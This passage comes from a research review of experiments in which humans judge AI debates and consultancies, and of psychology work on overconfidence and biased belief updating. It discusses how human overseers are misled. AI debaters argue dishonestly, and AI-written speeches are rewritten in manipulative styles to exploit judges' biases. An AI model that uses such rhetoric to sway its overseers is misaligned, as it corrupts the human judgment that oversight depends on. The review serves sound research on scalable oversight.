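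Judges also choose when to stop early, so their error rate may misstate the harm of stopping. It could understate the harm if they stop mostly on easy questions, or overstate it if they stop mostly when they are bored.

Other faults were more common in the review. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater did not use important evidence. In 38% the judge missed a clear argument, and in 29% the dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition. The researchers suggest requiring another round because it might have helped some of these judges correct their mistakes, though a judge who missed one clear argument may also miss the next.

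The judges also varied in skill. The two best together judged 36 human debates and were right in all of them, and every judge in the better half was right at least 90% of the time. Most of the 24 mistakes must therefore have come from the weaker half, so an average rate of premature certainty might fit few of the judges.

The researchers printed the debate that ended at 70% credence as an example of stopping too soon, and it shows why a second round is useful. The story, *The Avenger*, opens just after its narrator, Robert, has killed a scientist named Peter. The question was what a reader can understand about this scene by the end of the story. Debater A said that Robert is conflicted, and quoted the opening, where he feels a void and a tear runs down his cheek. Debater B said that Robert has fully embraced cold logic, and quoted him calling himself a being of logic who does not comprehend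 fear or love.

The judge chose B, complaining that A relied on early information. But the question was about the opening scene, so early information was the right kind to use. B's best quotation came from a flashback to before the killing that brought on the tear. Debater A could have pointed out both problems in a few sentences, but the judge stopped before A could reply.

### How often judges were nearly sure after one round

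Michael and colleagues don't publish the share of judges whose credence passed 95% after the first round, or how often those judges were right. These figures would be the most direct evidence on premature certainty. The university's archive holds the sessions under the title *Data for "Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts"*, so someone could probably calculate them in an afternoon.

For now, we have five randomly chosen transcripts from each condition. The data below show the judge's credence in her final answer for each of the five human debates.

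| Story | Before the debate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cosmic Yo-Yo* | 50% | 85% | 91% | 99% | Right |
| *The Princess and the Physicist* | 50% | 75% | 99% | – | Right |
| *Jupiter's Joke* | 50% | 65% | 50% | 90% | Wrong |
| *The Five Hells of Orion* | 50% | 99% | – | – | Right |
| *Volpla* | 50% | 75% | 99% | – | Right |

One of the five judges had a credence above 95% after the first round, having decided that a prisoner would not be excited to be in a cell. The full set of twenty random transcripts contains one more such case, a debate between two copies of GPT-4 about why the women of Venus were transfixed by men from Earth. Both judges ended their debates immediately, and both were right. Two cases in twenty are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to about 32%.

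The second judge had much better grounds for confidence than the first. One of the GPT-4 debaters had quoted a Venusian woman saying that the men of Venus were too excited about war to have time for women, and that this explained the attraction. The quotation nearly states the answer, so a credence of 99% seems about right. In the prisoner's case, each debater had quotations about both characters.

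The debate over *Cosmic Yo-Yo* shows the opposite fault, underconfidence. The question was what entitled a woman to claim an asteroid. Debater A's first speech quoted her explaining that small asteroids belong to whoever is on them, which was almost word for word the answer A was defending. After that speech, the judge's credence in A's answer was only 85%. Such caution would produce the underconfidence below 90%.

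We can't learn much from the movement test on these five paths. Their total belief movement is 0.82 and their total uncertainty reduction is 1.12, so the judges approached certainty a little more steadily than the theorem predicts. If we add the correct answers as final credences, the totals become 1.63 and 1.25, and movement exceeds reduction entirely because of the one wrong verdict.

The transcripts suggest that some judges may have entered 99% simply because they were finished. Twelve of the twenty final credences are exactly 99%. In *The Princess and the Physicist*, the judge was at 75% for A after the first round. In the second, debater B offered no argument and asked for the vote as a kindness. The judge then reported 99% for A, remarking that the debate had taken too long and that B's emojis were annoying even if B was the honest one. Going from 75% to 99% requires evidence with a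 likelihood ratio of 33. B's failure to argue was some evidence for A, but a judge who allows that B may be honest doesn't sound 99% sure.

Interim credences can be unreliable too. In one consultancy, the judge had warned GPT-4 to bring new evidence or lose the vote. After the third round the judge reported 99% against GPT-4's answer, and after the fourth went back to 50%. A rational judge at 99% should expect that to happen at most one time in fifty. It looks more like a threat than a belief, since the experts could see the judge's credences. (The 99% was on the right answer. Several rounds later the judge settled on the wrong one, at 80%.)

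If reports like these are common, part of the measured overconfidence comes from how judges report their beliefs, not from the beliefs themselves. The distinction makes little difference for training an AI system, because the reward depends on the number the judge enters, but the remedy depends heavily on it. A judge who enters 99% just to end the session needs another way to end it, while one who believes the number needs more evidence or better calibration.

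A judge can also become certain slowly and still be wrong. In another debate the researchers printed, the honest debater told a lie, hoping it would help, and the dishonest one exposed it. The judge took four rounds to reach 99% for the wrong answer. In long consultancies, a judge could also end up favoring the wrong answer without ever becoming certain. In one about a Russian spy who sells arms to Cubans, the judge questioned a dishonest consultant for eleven rounds, never went above 70%, and ended with 60% on the wrong answer. That mistake would have done little damage as an oversight signal, because the verdict included the judge's doubt.

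### Later experiments

Nobody seems to have repeated the round-by-round measurement with human judges in 2025 or 2026. Carro and colleagues gave their judges three fixed rounds of debate but asked for confidence only before the first and after the last. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) likewise reports how far people moved between their initial and final judgments. The New York group began a follow-up on computer code, and *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots with five judges who could not program. Each pilot had ten debates and ten consultancies. At the error rate of the original human debates, ten debates would produce one or two mistakes, far too few to study confident mistakes.

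The closest thing to a replication is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), in which AI systems debated the same kind of story before judges who could not read it. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, says that the human judges in that experiment were reasonably calibrated, or at least not overconfident. Those debates ran for a set number of rounds, so no judge could leave after the opening statements. The fixed length could explain the better calibration, but so could the different debaters or the different judges. Michael also warns that his own group's result comes from a single domain.

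Letting judges stop when they like also hides whether early certainty lasts. In the twenty random transcripts, judges reported a credence of 90% or more 18 times, and 16 of those reports were the last of the session. The overconfidence at the top of the New York calibration curves therefore comes mostly from judges who were about to stop, and there is almost no record of how a judge's credence of 96% changes when the debate continues. Such judges should stay near 96% through the later rounds if early certainty is usually justified, and many of them should become less sure if it is usually premature. Testing this would require keeping judges in the debate for a fixed number of rounds and still asking for a credence after each one.

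## Experiments that record confidence before and after AI arguments

Since the New York experiment, researchers have mostly asked people for their confidence once before they read an AI system's arguments and once afterwards. This is cheaper than asking after every round, so the samples can be larger. The questions have also changed. As recently as 2024, the judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* answered questions about stories they couldn't read, so they began with little idea of the answer. Most of the newer experiments ask about the real world, where people already have beliefs, some of them false.

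Salman Rahman and colleagues, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. Gabriel Recchia and colleagues, in *Confirmation bias*, had people check a language model's answers to questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Carro and colleagues chose scientific and technological developments that few people know well as their topics. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had people read AI-written debates about who was guilty in a detective story, and asked how confident they were only after they had given a verdict.

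| Experiment | People | When they gave their confidence | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 | Before and after three rounds | Rating, 0 to 100 |
| Recchia and colleagues, Study 1 | 192 | Before and after talking to the model | Probability |
| Recchia and colleagues, Study 2 | 106 | Before the model's answer, after it, and after online research | Probability |
| Carro and colleagues | 507 | Before and after three rounds | Rating, 0 to 100 |
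| Liu and colleagues | 369 | After the verdict only | Rating, 1 to 7 |

### What debate and consultancy did to confidence

Rahman and colleagues ran 448 debates, in which GPT-4o argued both sides, and 448 consultancies, in which it argued one. The judge could question the model, and each session took about eleven minutes. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Accuracy changed little in consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

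Judges often switched answers, despite the small net change. In 140 of the consultancies, the judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, and half of these judges ended up wrong. In another 83, the judge began with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, and three quarters of these judges switched to the right answer. The consultant was only a little more persuasive when it was right.

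Consultancy also made some judges more confident in their mistakes. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20 points in consultancies and by 10 in debates. Carro and colleagues' judges also came out of consultancy more confident, but their accuracy went from 51% to 49%.

Judges in the COVID-19 experiment had an average Brier score of 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after a consultancy (lower is better). Answering 50% to every question, which expresses no opinion, scores 0.25. Judges did only slightly better than this after a debate, and worse after a consultancy.

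The comparison with 0.25 depends on the formula, because some researchers add up the squared errors on both answers, which doubles the score. The judges' error rates suggest that this experiment used the usual formula, without the doubling. Under that formula, a person who is completely certain of every answer has a Brier score equal to her error rate. Judges were wrong 30% of the time after debate and 40% after consultancy, and their scores are somewhat lower than 0.30 and 0.40, as expected for people who were overconfident but not always certain. If the scores were doubled, the judges must have been far surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones, which doesn't fit the calibration curves. Rahman and colleagues found overconfidence after both debate and consultancy, especially at ratings above 80.

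A judge who reported the average accuracy every time would have scored 0.21 after debate and 0.24 after consultancy. The real judges did worse in both cases, as the judges in New York did on the log score.

However, 0.25 is only a rough benchmark here because the judges' ratings are not credences. The researchers' "low" group runs from 0 to 40, and if those ratings went into the Brier score unchanged, an unsure judge would score worse than someone guessing at 50%. The gap between debate and consultancy is more reliable evidence, since judges used the same scale for both.

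The October 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues also favours debate, but less clearly than it appears to from the headline numbers. Each participant read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, with three short speeches from each side. The researchers wanted about half of the participants to begin with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Each debate was about a narrower question, such as whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported exploratory research.

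Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.028). But the 507 participants were divided among five conditions, and judging by the percentages, only 92 were in the debate condition and 80 in consultancy. The debate group also happened to start well below 50%, so it had more mistakes to correct. With groups this small, the difference between its final accuracy of 58% and the consultancy group's 49% could be due to chance.

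### Trusting a model that is usually right

A consultant who is wrong half the time is much less reliable than the AI systems people normally use. Recchia and colleagues tested a more realistic case. Their model was right on 75% of the questions, and they told participants that it was right most of the time but not always.

In Study 1, 192 people each answered four questions with two possible answers. They gave a credence, talked to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, for as long as they liked, and then gave a second credence. The paper estimates that their credence in the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%. The six-point gap between 81% and the model's 75% accuracy does not by itself show that people trusted the model too much, because 81% is not an ordinary average. The researchers averaged the logarithms of the odds and converted the result back to a probability, which gives extra weight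 to people who are nearly certain. By that method, one person at 99% and another at 50% average 91%, although their plain average is about 75%.

How far people moved is a fairer measure. Learning the answer of a model that is right 75% of the time should multiply the odds on that answer by 3. Participants multiplied them by 3.8 on average, which is a little too much if they learned nothing else from the conversation. They did learn something else, because they multiplied the odds by 4.5 when the model's answer was right and by only 2.2 when it was wrong. Even so, a factor of 2.2 raises confidence in a wrong answer from 50% to 69%. Participants were 71% accurate in the end, but would have been 75% accurate if they had always accepted the model's answer.

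The extended version of the paper also gives Brier scores for Study 1: 0.329 for people who only talked to the model and 0.376 for people who first read its arguments for both answers. These groups were wrong 31% and 27% of the time, so under the usual formula they would have scored only 0.31 and 0.27 even if they had been completely certain of every answer. The reported scores are higher, so they can't be compared with 0.25. They probably add up the errors on both answers, and halving them gives about 0.16 and 0.19, both comfortably better than 0.25. The version published in 2026 reduces Study 1 to a brief preliminary experiment and omits these scores.

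Study 1 therefore gives little sign that people trusted the model far too much overall, but Study 2 is more worrying. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to work through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a credence, read GPT-4's answer, gave a second credence, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and gave a third. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the questions and wrong on 12. Half of the participants also received research suggestions from GPT-4, but these did not make them more accurate.

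On average, the research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when that answer was wrong. Many participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. One wrote of a wrong answer, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

Some increase in confidence after a fruitless search is reasonable. Suppose a participant is 75% confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it. If the answer is wrong, her research has a 30% chance of finding a contradiction, and if it is right, a 5% chance of finding an apparent one. Her confidence should rise to 80% if she finds nothing and fall to 33% if she finds a contradiction. Across many such participants given wrong answers, average confidence should fall from 75% to 66%, because the 30% who find a contradiction should each lose far more confidence than the others gain. In Study 2, average confidence in wrong answers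 rose instead.

Participants may have treated finding nothing as stronger evidence than it was, or discounted the contradictions they did find. Either would fit the paper's title. But web pages may also have misled them. GPT-4 was trained largely on online text, so when it gets a question wrong, the pages a novice finds may support a wrong answer too. The experiment had only 12 wrong answers, so a few such questions could account for much of the result.

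The researchers offered the last 39 participants $15 for each correct answer, but their confidence in wrong answers still rose during the research. A separate group of ten people, who never saw GPT-4's answers, were right 73% of the time, about the same as the 106 who did. Two of the ten scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106. Ten people are too few to establish that the model's answers held the others back, but their scores show that a determined person could find most of the correct answers online.

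### Whether confidence signals accuracy

An overseer's confidence can be too high and still be useful, for example for deciding which labels to keep, if confident judges are right more often. The two experiments from October 2026 gave conflicting results on whether they are. Carro and colleagues pooled judgments that people made after reading a debate and found that 61.3% were right overall, compared with 74.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 75. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the 107 judges who rated their confidence 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, while the judges as a whole were right about 52% of the time.

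Both groups of confident judges are small. Based on the percentages Carro and colleagues report, about 60 people rated their confidence at 85 or more and 45 of them were right, so the true rate could be anywhere from 63% to 84%. The confident judges of detective stories could easily have been as accurate as everyone else. But the gap between 75% and less than 50% is too wide to be explained by chance, unless a single unusual story caused much of it.

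The difference in scales probably doesn't explain the disagreement between the two experiments. A 6 on a seven-point scale may not mean the same as 85 out of 100, but 29% of the judges in one experiment chose 6 or 7, and 28% of those in the other chose 85 or more. So both groups were roughly the most confident quarter of the judges in their experiment.

The selection of debates probably matters more. Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether rhetoric could exploit common biases in human judgment. They started with four ordinary debates and had an AI system rewrite one side's speeches in various manipulative styles. The rewritten side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. They showed each rewritten debate to six AI models and kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the rewritten side and none changed away from it. About 80% of the human judges read a debate that had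 passed this test.

The rewriting shifted human verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points. Since that side was right half the time, this would not lower overall accuracy. But it could make confidence a less reliable sign of accuracy, since judges whose confidence comes from the rhetoric will be right only about half the time. More confident judges were somewhat more likely to side with the rewritten speeches, with the odds rising by 19% for each point on the confidence scale, though this result is borderline (p = 0.048).

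Detective stories are also an unusual task, because their writers plant evidence against innocent people. Liu and colleagues made the task harder by pairing the real culprit with the innocent suspect whom readers on a mystery website had blamed most. In *The Diamond Necklace*, a colonel wears a baggy suit with large pockets, but the useful clue is a set of heel marks in a carpet. Thirteen judges explained their verdict by who had the opportunity to take the necklace, and many of them cited those pockets. Only two of the 13 were right. Judges who said they were very familiar with mysteries were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who said they were unfamiliar with them.

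There were also only four stories, and accuracy among the judges who explained their verdicts ranged from 72% on the easiest to 29% on the hardest. If judges were most confident on the hardest story, confidence could seem useless as a guide to accuracy even if more confident judges did better within each story. Carro and colleagues used 100 different points of dispute, so no single misleading one could have had this effect.

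Prior beliefs are probably another large part of the explanation. Someone who remembers reading about Concorde has good reason, apart from the debate, to be confident that supersonic airliners existed. Nobody knows anything about a fictional briefcase except what the two debaters say, so confidence can reflect only how convincing they were. The COVID-19 experiment supports this explanation. The rates published by Rahman and colleagues imply that, before reading any arguments, judges with a confidence of 70 or more were right about 69% of the time, compared with about 55% for less confident judges.

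A lack of prior knowledge cannot be the whole explanation, though. The New York judges knew nothing about their stories either, and Michael and colleagues found that the judges' most confident verdicts in human debates were right 88% of the time. The judges of detective stories read six speeches in a fixed order and, unlike the New York judges, could not check quotations, ask questions or call for another round. To show which of these differences matters, an experiment would need to vary them separately and use many more than four stories. For now, evidence that judges' confidence predicts their accuracy on one kind of question is a poor reason to rely on it for another kind.

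### What two measurements show about timing

Recording confidence before and after the arguments helps researchers separate the overconfidence judges start with from what the arguments add. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges whose initial confidence was 70 or more were already too sure, since they were right only about 69% of the time. The published rates imply that about 19% of them switched answers after a debate and 31% after a consultancy. If their average initial confidence was around 85% and we treat it as a probability, a rational judge should expect to end up favouring the other answer at most 30% of the time, which is about how often these judges switched after a consultancy.

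Measuring confidence twice is also more useful when people start with an opinion, because the movement test cannot detect a problem in a single move from 50%. If a group of judges starts at 80% for some answer, their average credence in that answer should still be 80% afterwards. A rise would suggest that they were defending what they already believed, while a fall would suggest that they started out too confident or were too easily swayed.

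Measuring confidence only before and after a debate doesn't show when a judge became certain. Two judges who go from 50% to 90% over a three-round debate have identical records, even if one reached 90% after the opening statements and hardly listened to the rest, while the other passed through 60% and 75% on the way. If a judge reaches 97% for the wrong answer after one round and later falls back to 60%, the final measurement records only the 60%. These experiments therefore miss any premature certainty that later rounds correct.

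Conversation length is a poor substitute for the missing credences. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people could question a language model for as long as they liked. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. People who sent no messages did best, though many of them probably knew the answer already. Treating short conversations as a sign of premature certainty would therefore have singled out people who tended to be right.

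In the detective stories, judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time when it spoke second. We would expect this if judges made up their minds during the opening speeches. Liu and colleagues treat it as an effect of speaking order, but each story was tested in only one order. The accuser of the real culprit spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the first two may simply have been easier for people. (They were not easier for the six AI models, which on the original debates gave 5 correct verdicts out of 12 for those two stories and 8 out of 12 for the others.) Swapping the order within each story would separate the effect of order from the difficulty of the stories, but it would not measure how certain judges were during the opening speeches.

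In Study 2 by Recchia and colleagues, the middle credence shows that some of the misplaced confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers came after participants had seen its explanations, during the research that was meant to catch the errors. The first and last credences alone could not have separated this later increase from the effect of the explanations. The researchers analysed the average at each of the three points, but the experiment produced about 5,000 individual series of credences, far more than the movement test needs. Those series could show whether the people who were nearly certain before they started their research learned least from it.

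## Laboratory experiments on extreme confidence and belief updating

Nobody can calculate how sure a judge should be after reading a debater's speech. For half a century, psychologists and economists have studied simpler tasks, in which the experimenter can calculate this or at least knows the right answer beyond dispute.

### Answers that people called certain

In *Knowing with Certainty*, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1977) asked people general-knowledge questions and had them state the probability that each answer was right. When people said 100%, they were wrong about a fifth of the time. People were overconfident whether they wrote their own answers or chose between two.

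A percentage scale leaves little room to distinguish levels of extreme confidence, so the researchers also asked for odds, which have no upper limit. People compared two causes of death, said which was more common in the United States, and gave the odds that they were right. Odds of 100 to 1 correspond to about 99% confidence, but people who gave them were right only about three times in four. At odds of 1,000 to 1 and above, they were right roughly 80% to 90% of the time. About 30% of participants gave odds of more than 50 to 1 that homicide is more common than suicide, although suicide is more common. Someone who gave odds of a million to one on a wrong answer would get a log score of about −20, three times the penalty for being wrong at 99% confidence.

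To test whether participants meant the extreme odds they gave, the researchers offered them a bet on every answer to which they had given odds of 50 to 1 or more. The participant would pay a dollar for each of these answers that was wrong. In return, the experimenter would draw one chip per answer from a bag of 100 white chips and 2 red ones, and pay the participant a dollar for each red chip. The bet favours anyone whose odds are accurate. Most people accepted, although their answers were far more likely to be wrong than a chip was to be red.

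The questions may have been unfair, however. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, argued that people who write general-knowledge tests prefer misleading questions. A test is more likely to ask whether New York or Rome is farther north, which almost everyone gets wrong, than whether Berlin or Rome is. Someone whose rules of thumb work well in ordinary life will look overconfident on questions picked because those rules fail.

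They tested this on 80 students at the University of Konstanz. Each student answered 50 ordinary quiz questions and 300 questions about which of two West German cities had more inhabitants. The 300 questions covered every possible pair among 25 randomly drawn large cities.

| | Quiz questions | Random city pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| Answers that were right | 52.9% | 71.7% |
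| Right when the student was certain | 72.4% | 90.8% |

Average overconfidence disappeared on the random pairs. Extreme overconfidence shrank by two thirds, but 9% of the answers that students called certain were still wrong. Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute these errors to faulty memory. Someone who misremembers a city's population has no reason to doubt their answer.

At the end, the students estimated, on average, that 93% of the answers they had called certain were right. The true figure was 89%. So they didn't take their own certainty literally. Similarly, some New York judges seem to have entered 99% only because they had finished. The people who accepted the bet apparently did mean their odds, though an experimenter had just told them that the game favored a well-calibrated player.

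The New York researchers also selected their questions for difficulty, so their judges faced questions more like the quiz questions than the random city pairs. People who check activity flagged by an automated filter are in the same position. This is a reason to expect overconfidence in oversight, but it is a weak excuse, because the New York judges learned the official answer after every session and had months to notice that the questions were tricky.

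Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu showed in *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence* (1994) that random error in people's reports is another source of apparent overconfidence. Suppose a judge's evidence warrants credences of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% equally often, and each credence she reports is equally likely to be ten points too high or ten points too low.

| She reports | The warranted credence was | Share right |
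|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | 80% | 80% |
| 80% | 70% or 90% | 80% |
| 70% | 60% or 80% | 70% |
| 60% | 70% | 70% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% |

A judge whose reports contain random error but are right on average will be overconfident at the top of the scale and underconfident at the bottom, because the highest reports are disproportionately those in which the error happened to be upwards. Gigerenzer and colleagues found this pattern on the random city pairs. The New York judges showed a similar one in human debates, where they were too sure above 90% and not sure enough below it. Random error could therefore account for part of what looked like premature certainty in New York. It can't explain why average confidence on the quiz questions was 14 points above average accuracy, because random errors cancel out in an average.

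When a judge reports 99% confidence but should have reported 90%, the report is equally misleading as training data for an AI system whether the judge misread the evidence or picked the number carelessly. The cause does matter for choosing a remedy, because averaging several judges' reports reduces random error but not a bias they share.

### Weak evidence and strong evidence

When the odds are known, researchers can avoid both problems. They can choose the strength of the evidence in advance and average the reports for each strength, so that random errors largely cancel. Augenblick and colleagues did this in their experiments and found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones.

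In one online experiment, 500 participants learned about two decks of cards, one green and one purple. The green deck might have more spades, for example, and the purple deck correspondingly more diamonds. A computer picked a deck at random and showed each participant one card from it, and the participant stated the probability that it came from each deck. The decks had either 337 or 1,665 cards, so a participant might have to judge how strongly a spade favored a deck in which 202 of the 337 cards were spades. The 16 signal strengths ranged from almost uninformative to a likelihood ratio of about 20. Nearly all participants updated their beliefs in the right direction.

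If S is the natural logarithm of the true likelihood ratio, participants on average behaved as though it were

0.88 × S^0.76.

A rational person would have 1 in place of both numbers. The table shows what the formula implies for someone who starts at 50%.

| True likelihood ratio | Treated as | Warranted credence | Credence reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.16 | 52% | 54% |
| 1.2 | 1.27 | 55% | 56% |
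| 1.8 | 1.8 | 64% | 64% |
| 4 | 3.1 | 80% | 76% |
| 20 | 7.6 | 95% | 88% |

People switch from overreacting to underreacting when the likelihood ratio rises above about 1.8, which is the strength of evidence from a single card whose suit makes up 64% of one deck and 36% of the other. Earlier experiments of this type almost never used a ratio below 1.5, which helps explain why reviewers concluded that people generally underreact.

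The researchers suggest that people can tell which way a piece of evidence points but are unsure how far it should move them, so they fall back on a middling amount, which is too much for weak evidence and too little for strong evidence. What counts as middling seems to vary with the task. In a follow-up experiment with up to four decks, people switched from overreacting to underreacting at a ratio of about 2.1. In another, 500 basketball fans learned a team's chance of winning at some point in a game and updated it after each of the next four made or missed shots. Compared with a calculator built on past games, they gave shots in the first quarter about 1.6 times the proper weight and those in the fourth quarter less than two thirds of it. Their estimates imply a switch at a ratio of only about 1.2.

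The way debaters divide up their evidence could therefore affect a judge's confidence, with many weak arguments making her too sure even if a single strong one would leave her too cautious. Suppose that one answer ends up 20 arguments ahead, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1. Together they have a ratio of 6.7 and warrant a credence of 87%. A judge who weighs each argument as the formula predicts, and combines them correctly, reaches 95%. A single quotation with a ratio of 6.7 would have brought her to only 81%.

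But judges may consider several arguments at once. When Augenblick and colleagues showed people three cards together, they reacted less than they did to a single card of the same total strength. A judge who reads a speech as a bundle of small points might therefore underreact to it. The basketball fans received their evidence one event at a time, as a judge does over many short rounds, and they overreacted to weak events. But each fan saw only four baskets in a row, so it is uncertain how far the overreaction builds up over a long session.

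The same bias affects how much evidence people want. In a 2023 version of the paper, Augenblick and colleagues let participants buy up to three cards before guessing the deck. When a card had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1 or 1.2, even one cost more than it was worth, but most people bought at least one. When the ratio was about 2.7, the highest on offer, all three cards were worth their price, but 81% of people bought fewer. Curiosity may explain some of the wasteful purchases, and people may also avoid the lowest and highest options on any scale. Still, a judge who behaved this way would hear too many rounds of weak argument and stop too early when the arguments were strong.

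Participants' errors shrank somewhat with practice over the twelve rounds, and people who scored well on a short test of careful reasoning made smaller errors. But the pattern appears even where experienced people have money at stake. The researchers found too much movement while the outcome was far off and too little near the end, both in prices from about 260,000 sporting events and in twenty years of options on the American stock market.

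Two other papers suggest how the results might differ in oversight. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) presents a model that predicts overreaction when the environment is complex and the signals are noisy, as in most debates. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2024) reports that people given the same information underreacted when they inferred the underlying state and overreacted when they forecast an outcome. A judge deciding whether an answer is correct is making an inference, while one deciding whether a system will misbehave next month is making a forecast, so the two may err in opposite directions.

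### How an early favourite bends later evidence

In the card experiments, a participant's leaning had little chance to affect how she read the next card, because a card's suit is unambiguous. A character's tear or a witness's hesitation is more open to interpretation. Edward Russo and his collaborators developed a way to measure how people's leanings affect their interpretation of such evidence.

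A participant reads about two options, such as two restaurants, one attribute at a time. After each attribute, she rates on a nine-point scale which restaurant it favours and says which one is in the lead. Other people rate the same attributes without having formed a preference. Her distortion is the difference between her rating and theirs, counted as positive if it favours her current leader. If others rate the parking 5, which is neutral, and a participant leaning towards the first restaurant rates it 6.4 in that restaurant's favour, her distortion is 1.4 points. Professional salespeople who chose between two invented restaurants had an average distortion of 1.37 points.

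Russo, Medvec and Meloy (1996), in *The distortion of information during decisions*, gave some participants a reason to prefer one option from the start and let others develop a preference as they read. Both groups distorted later information in favour of the option they preferred. Russo, Meloy and Medvec (1998), in *Predecisional distortion of product information*, found the same effect even in participants who didn't have to choose anything, but had privately formed a favourite while reading fairly balanced information about two brands.

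Overseers often judge one output instead of comparing two. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2007) extended research on information distortion to that case in *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option*. Their theory was that people form an initial assessment and then interpret later information to fit it.

A trial is closer to oversight than choosing a restaurant is, because restaurant preferences are a matter of taste and hard to call wrong. Kurt Carlson and Russo tested whether mock jurors distorted the evidence they read towards the side they currently favoured. According to the press release on Newswise, they found significant evidence of this bias in both students and prospective jurors.

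Jurors are partly justified in letting earlier evidence affect how they weigh later evidence. If three reliable witnesses have placed the defendant elsewhere, it is reasonable to doubt a fourth who claims to have seen him at the scene. The distortion in the restaurant experiments is harder to excuse, because good parking is not evidence that the fish is fresh.

A small distortion could do considerable harm over several rounds. Suppose a judge is rightly at 70% for answer A, and the next three speeches have no value as evidence. If she reads each one as favouring A with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, she will end at 89%. The 1.5 is invented, because nobody can convert points on Russo's scale into likelihood ratios. If she had been leaning towards B instead, the same speeches would have made her surer of B.

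The method might encourage the bias, because participants have to say which option is leading after every item. *Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences* reports an experiment with 223 people in which leaving out these questions did not significantly change their final choices. This is mildly reassuring, but an experiment of that size could miss a modest effect.

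In three studies, *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* found that people who had not yet chosen an option looked for information about as even-handedly as they should, but then evaluated it in favour of the one they preferred. An observer who checked only a judge's questions would therefore miss this bias.

### Whether making a choice dulls later evidence

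The psychologist Leon Festinger believed that people resist contrary information once they have made a choice, because the choice commits them. Simon and colleagues (2004) note that others strongly criticised his evidence. Russo's experiments count against the stronger version of this view, since people distorted information before they chose. In the 1998 experiments, this distortion was about twice the familiar effect that follows a choice. People who withhold a verdict may therefore still distort new information.

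*Decisions Reduce Sensitivity to Subsequent Information*, by Zohar Bronfman and colleagues (2015), tested whether the act of choosing itself affects how people use later evidence. Participants saw a series of numbers. Partway through, they either judged whether the average so far was high or low, or just pressed a button. They then saw more numbers and estimated the average of the whole series. Their estimates were less accurate when they had made a judgment partway through, because they gave less weight to the numbers that followed. In a second experiment, with visual patterns, choosing made people less likely to revise their decision.

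Bronfman and colleagues concluded that making a choice reduces sensitivity to all later evidence, whether it supports the choice or contradicts it. Bharath Chandra Talluri and colleagues (2018), in *Confirmation Bias through Selective Overweighting of Choice-Consistent Evidence*, found instead that people were more sensitive to later evidence when it agreed with their choice. Their participants watched two clouds of moving dots, chose a direction after the first, and estimated the overall direction after the second. Max Rollwage and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Drives a Neural Confirmation Bias*, recorded brain activity during a similar task. After a confident choice, the brain responded more strongly to confirming evidence and barely responded to contrary evidence.

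Peter Kvam and colleagues (2015) found what looks like the opposite result in *Interference Effects of Choice on Confidence*. Their participants also watched moving dots, and either chose a direction or pressed a button without choosing. Their confidence ratings a moment later were less extreme when they had chosen. If choosing generally inflated certainty, those ratings should have been more extreme.

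This contradicts Talluri and colleagues more than it does Bronfman and colleagues. A judge might choose answer A with a warranted 80% confidence and from then on treat a likelihood ratio of 4 as only 2.

| | Next evidence favours A | Next evidence favours B |
|---|---|---|
| Full sensitivity | 94% | 50% |
| Dulled after choosing | 89% | 67% |

Reduced sensitivity to evidence makes her slower to abandon A, as in Bronfman's experiments. It also makes her less sure of A than she would otherwise be when the evidence continues to support it, as it usually will if A is right. This would make Kvam's participants less extreme on average, because they mostly chose correctly and continued to receive the same kind of evidence. Kvam and colleagues instead explain their result with a model that uses the mathematics of quantum theory.

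If choosing an answer makes people less sensitive to all later evidence, it can preserve premature certainty but doesn't create it. If it makes them less sensitive only to contrary evidence, a judge who commits herself in the first round will also grow more certain than she should. Experiments have produced conflicting results on which happens, and in all of them the evidence lasted only seconds. A New York judge who reported 75% after the opening speeches had not formally chosen an answer, but she may well have had a favourite, and Russo's results suggest that having a favourite was enough to affect how she read the next round.

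### Irrelevant details can undo certainty

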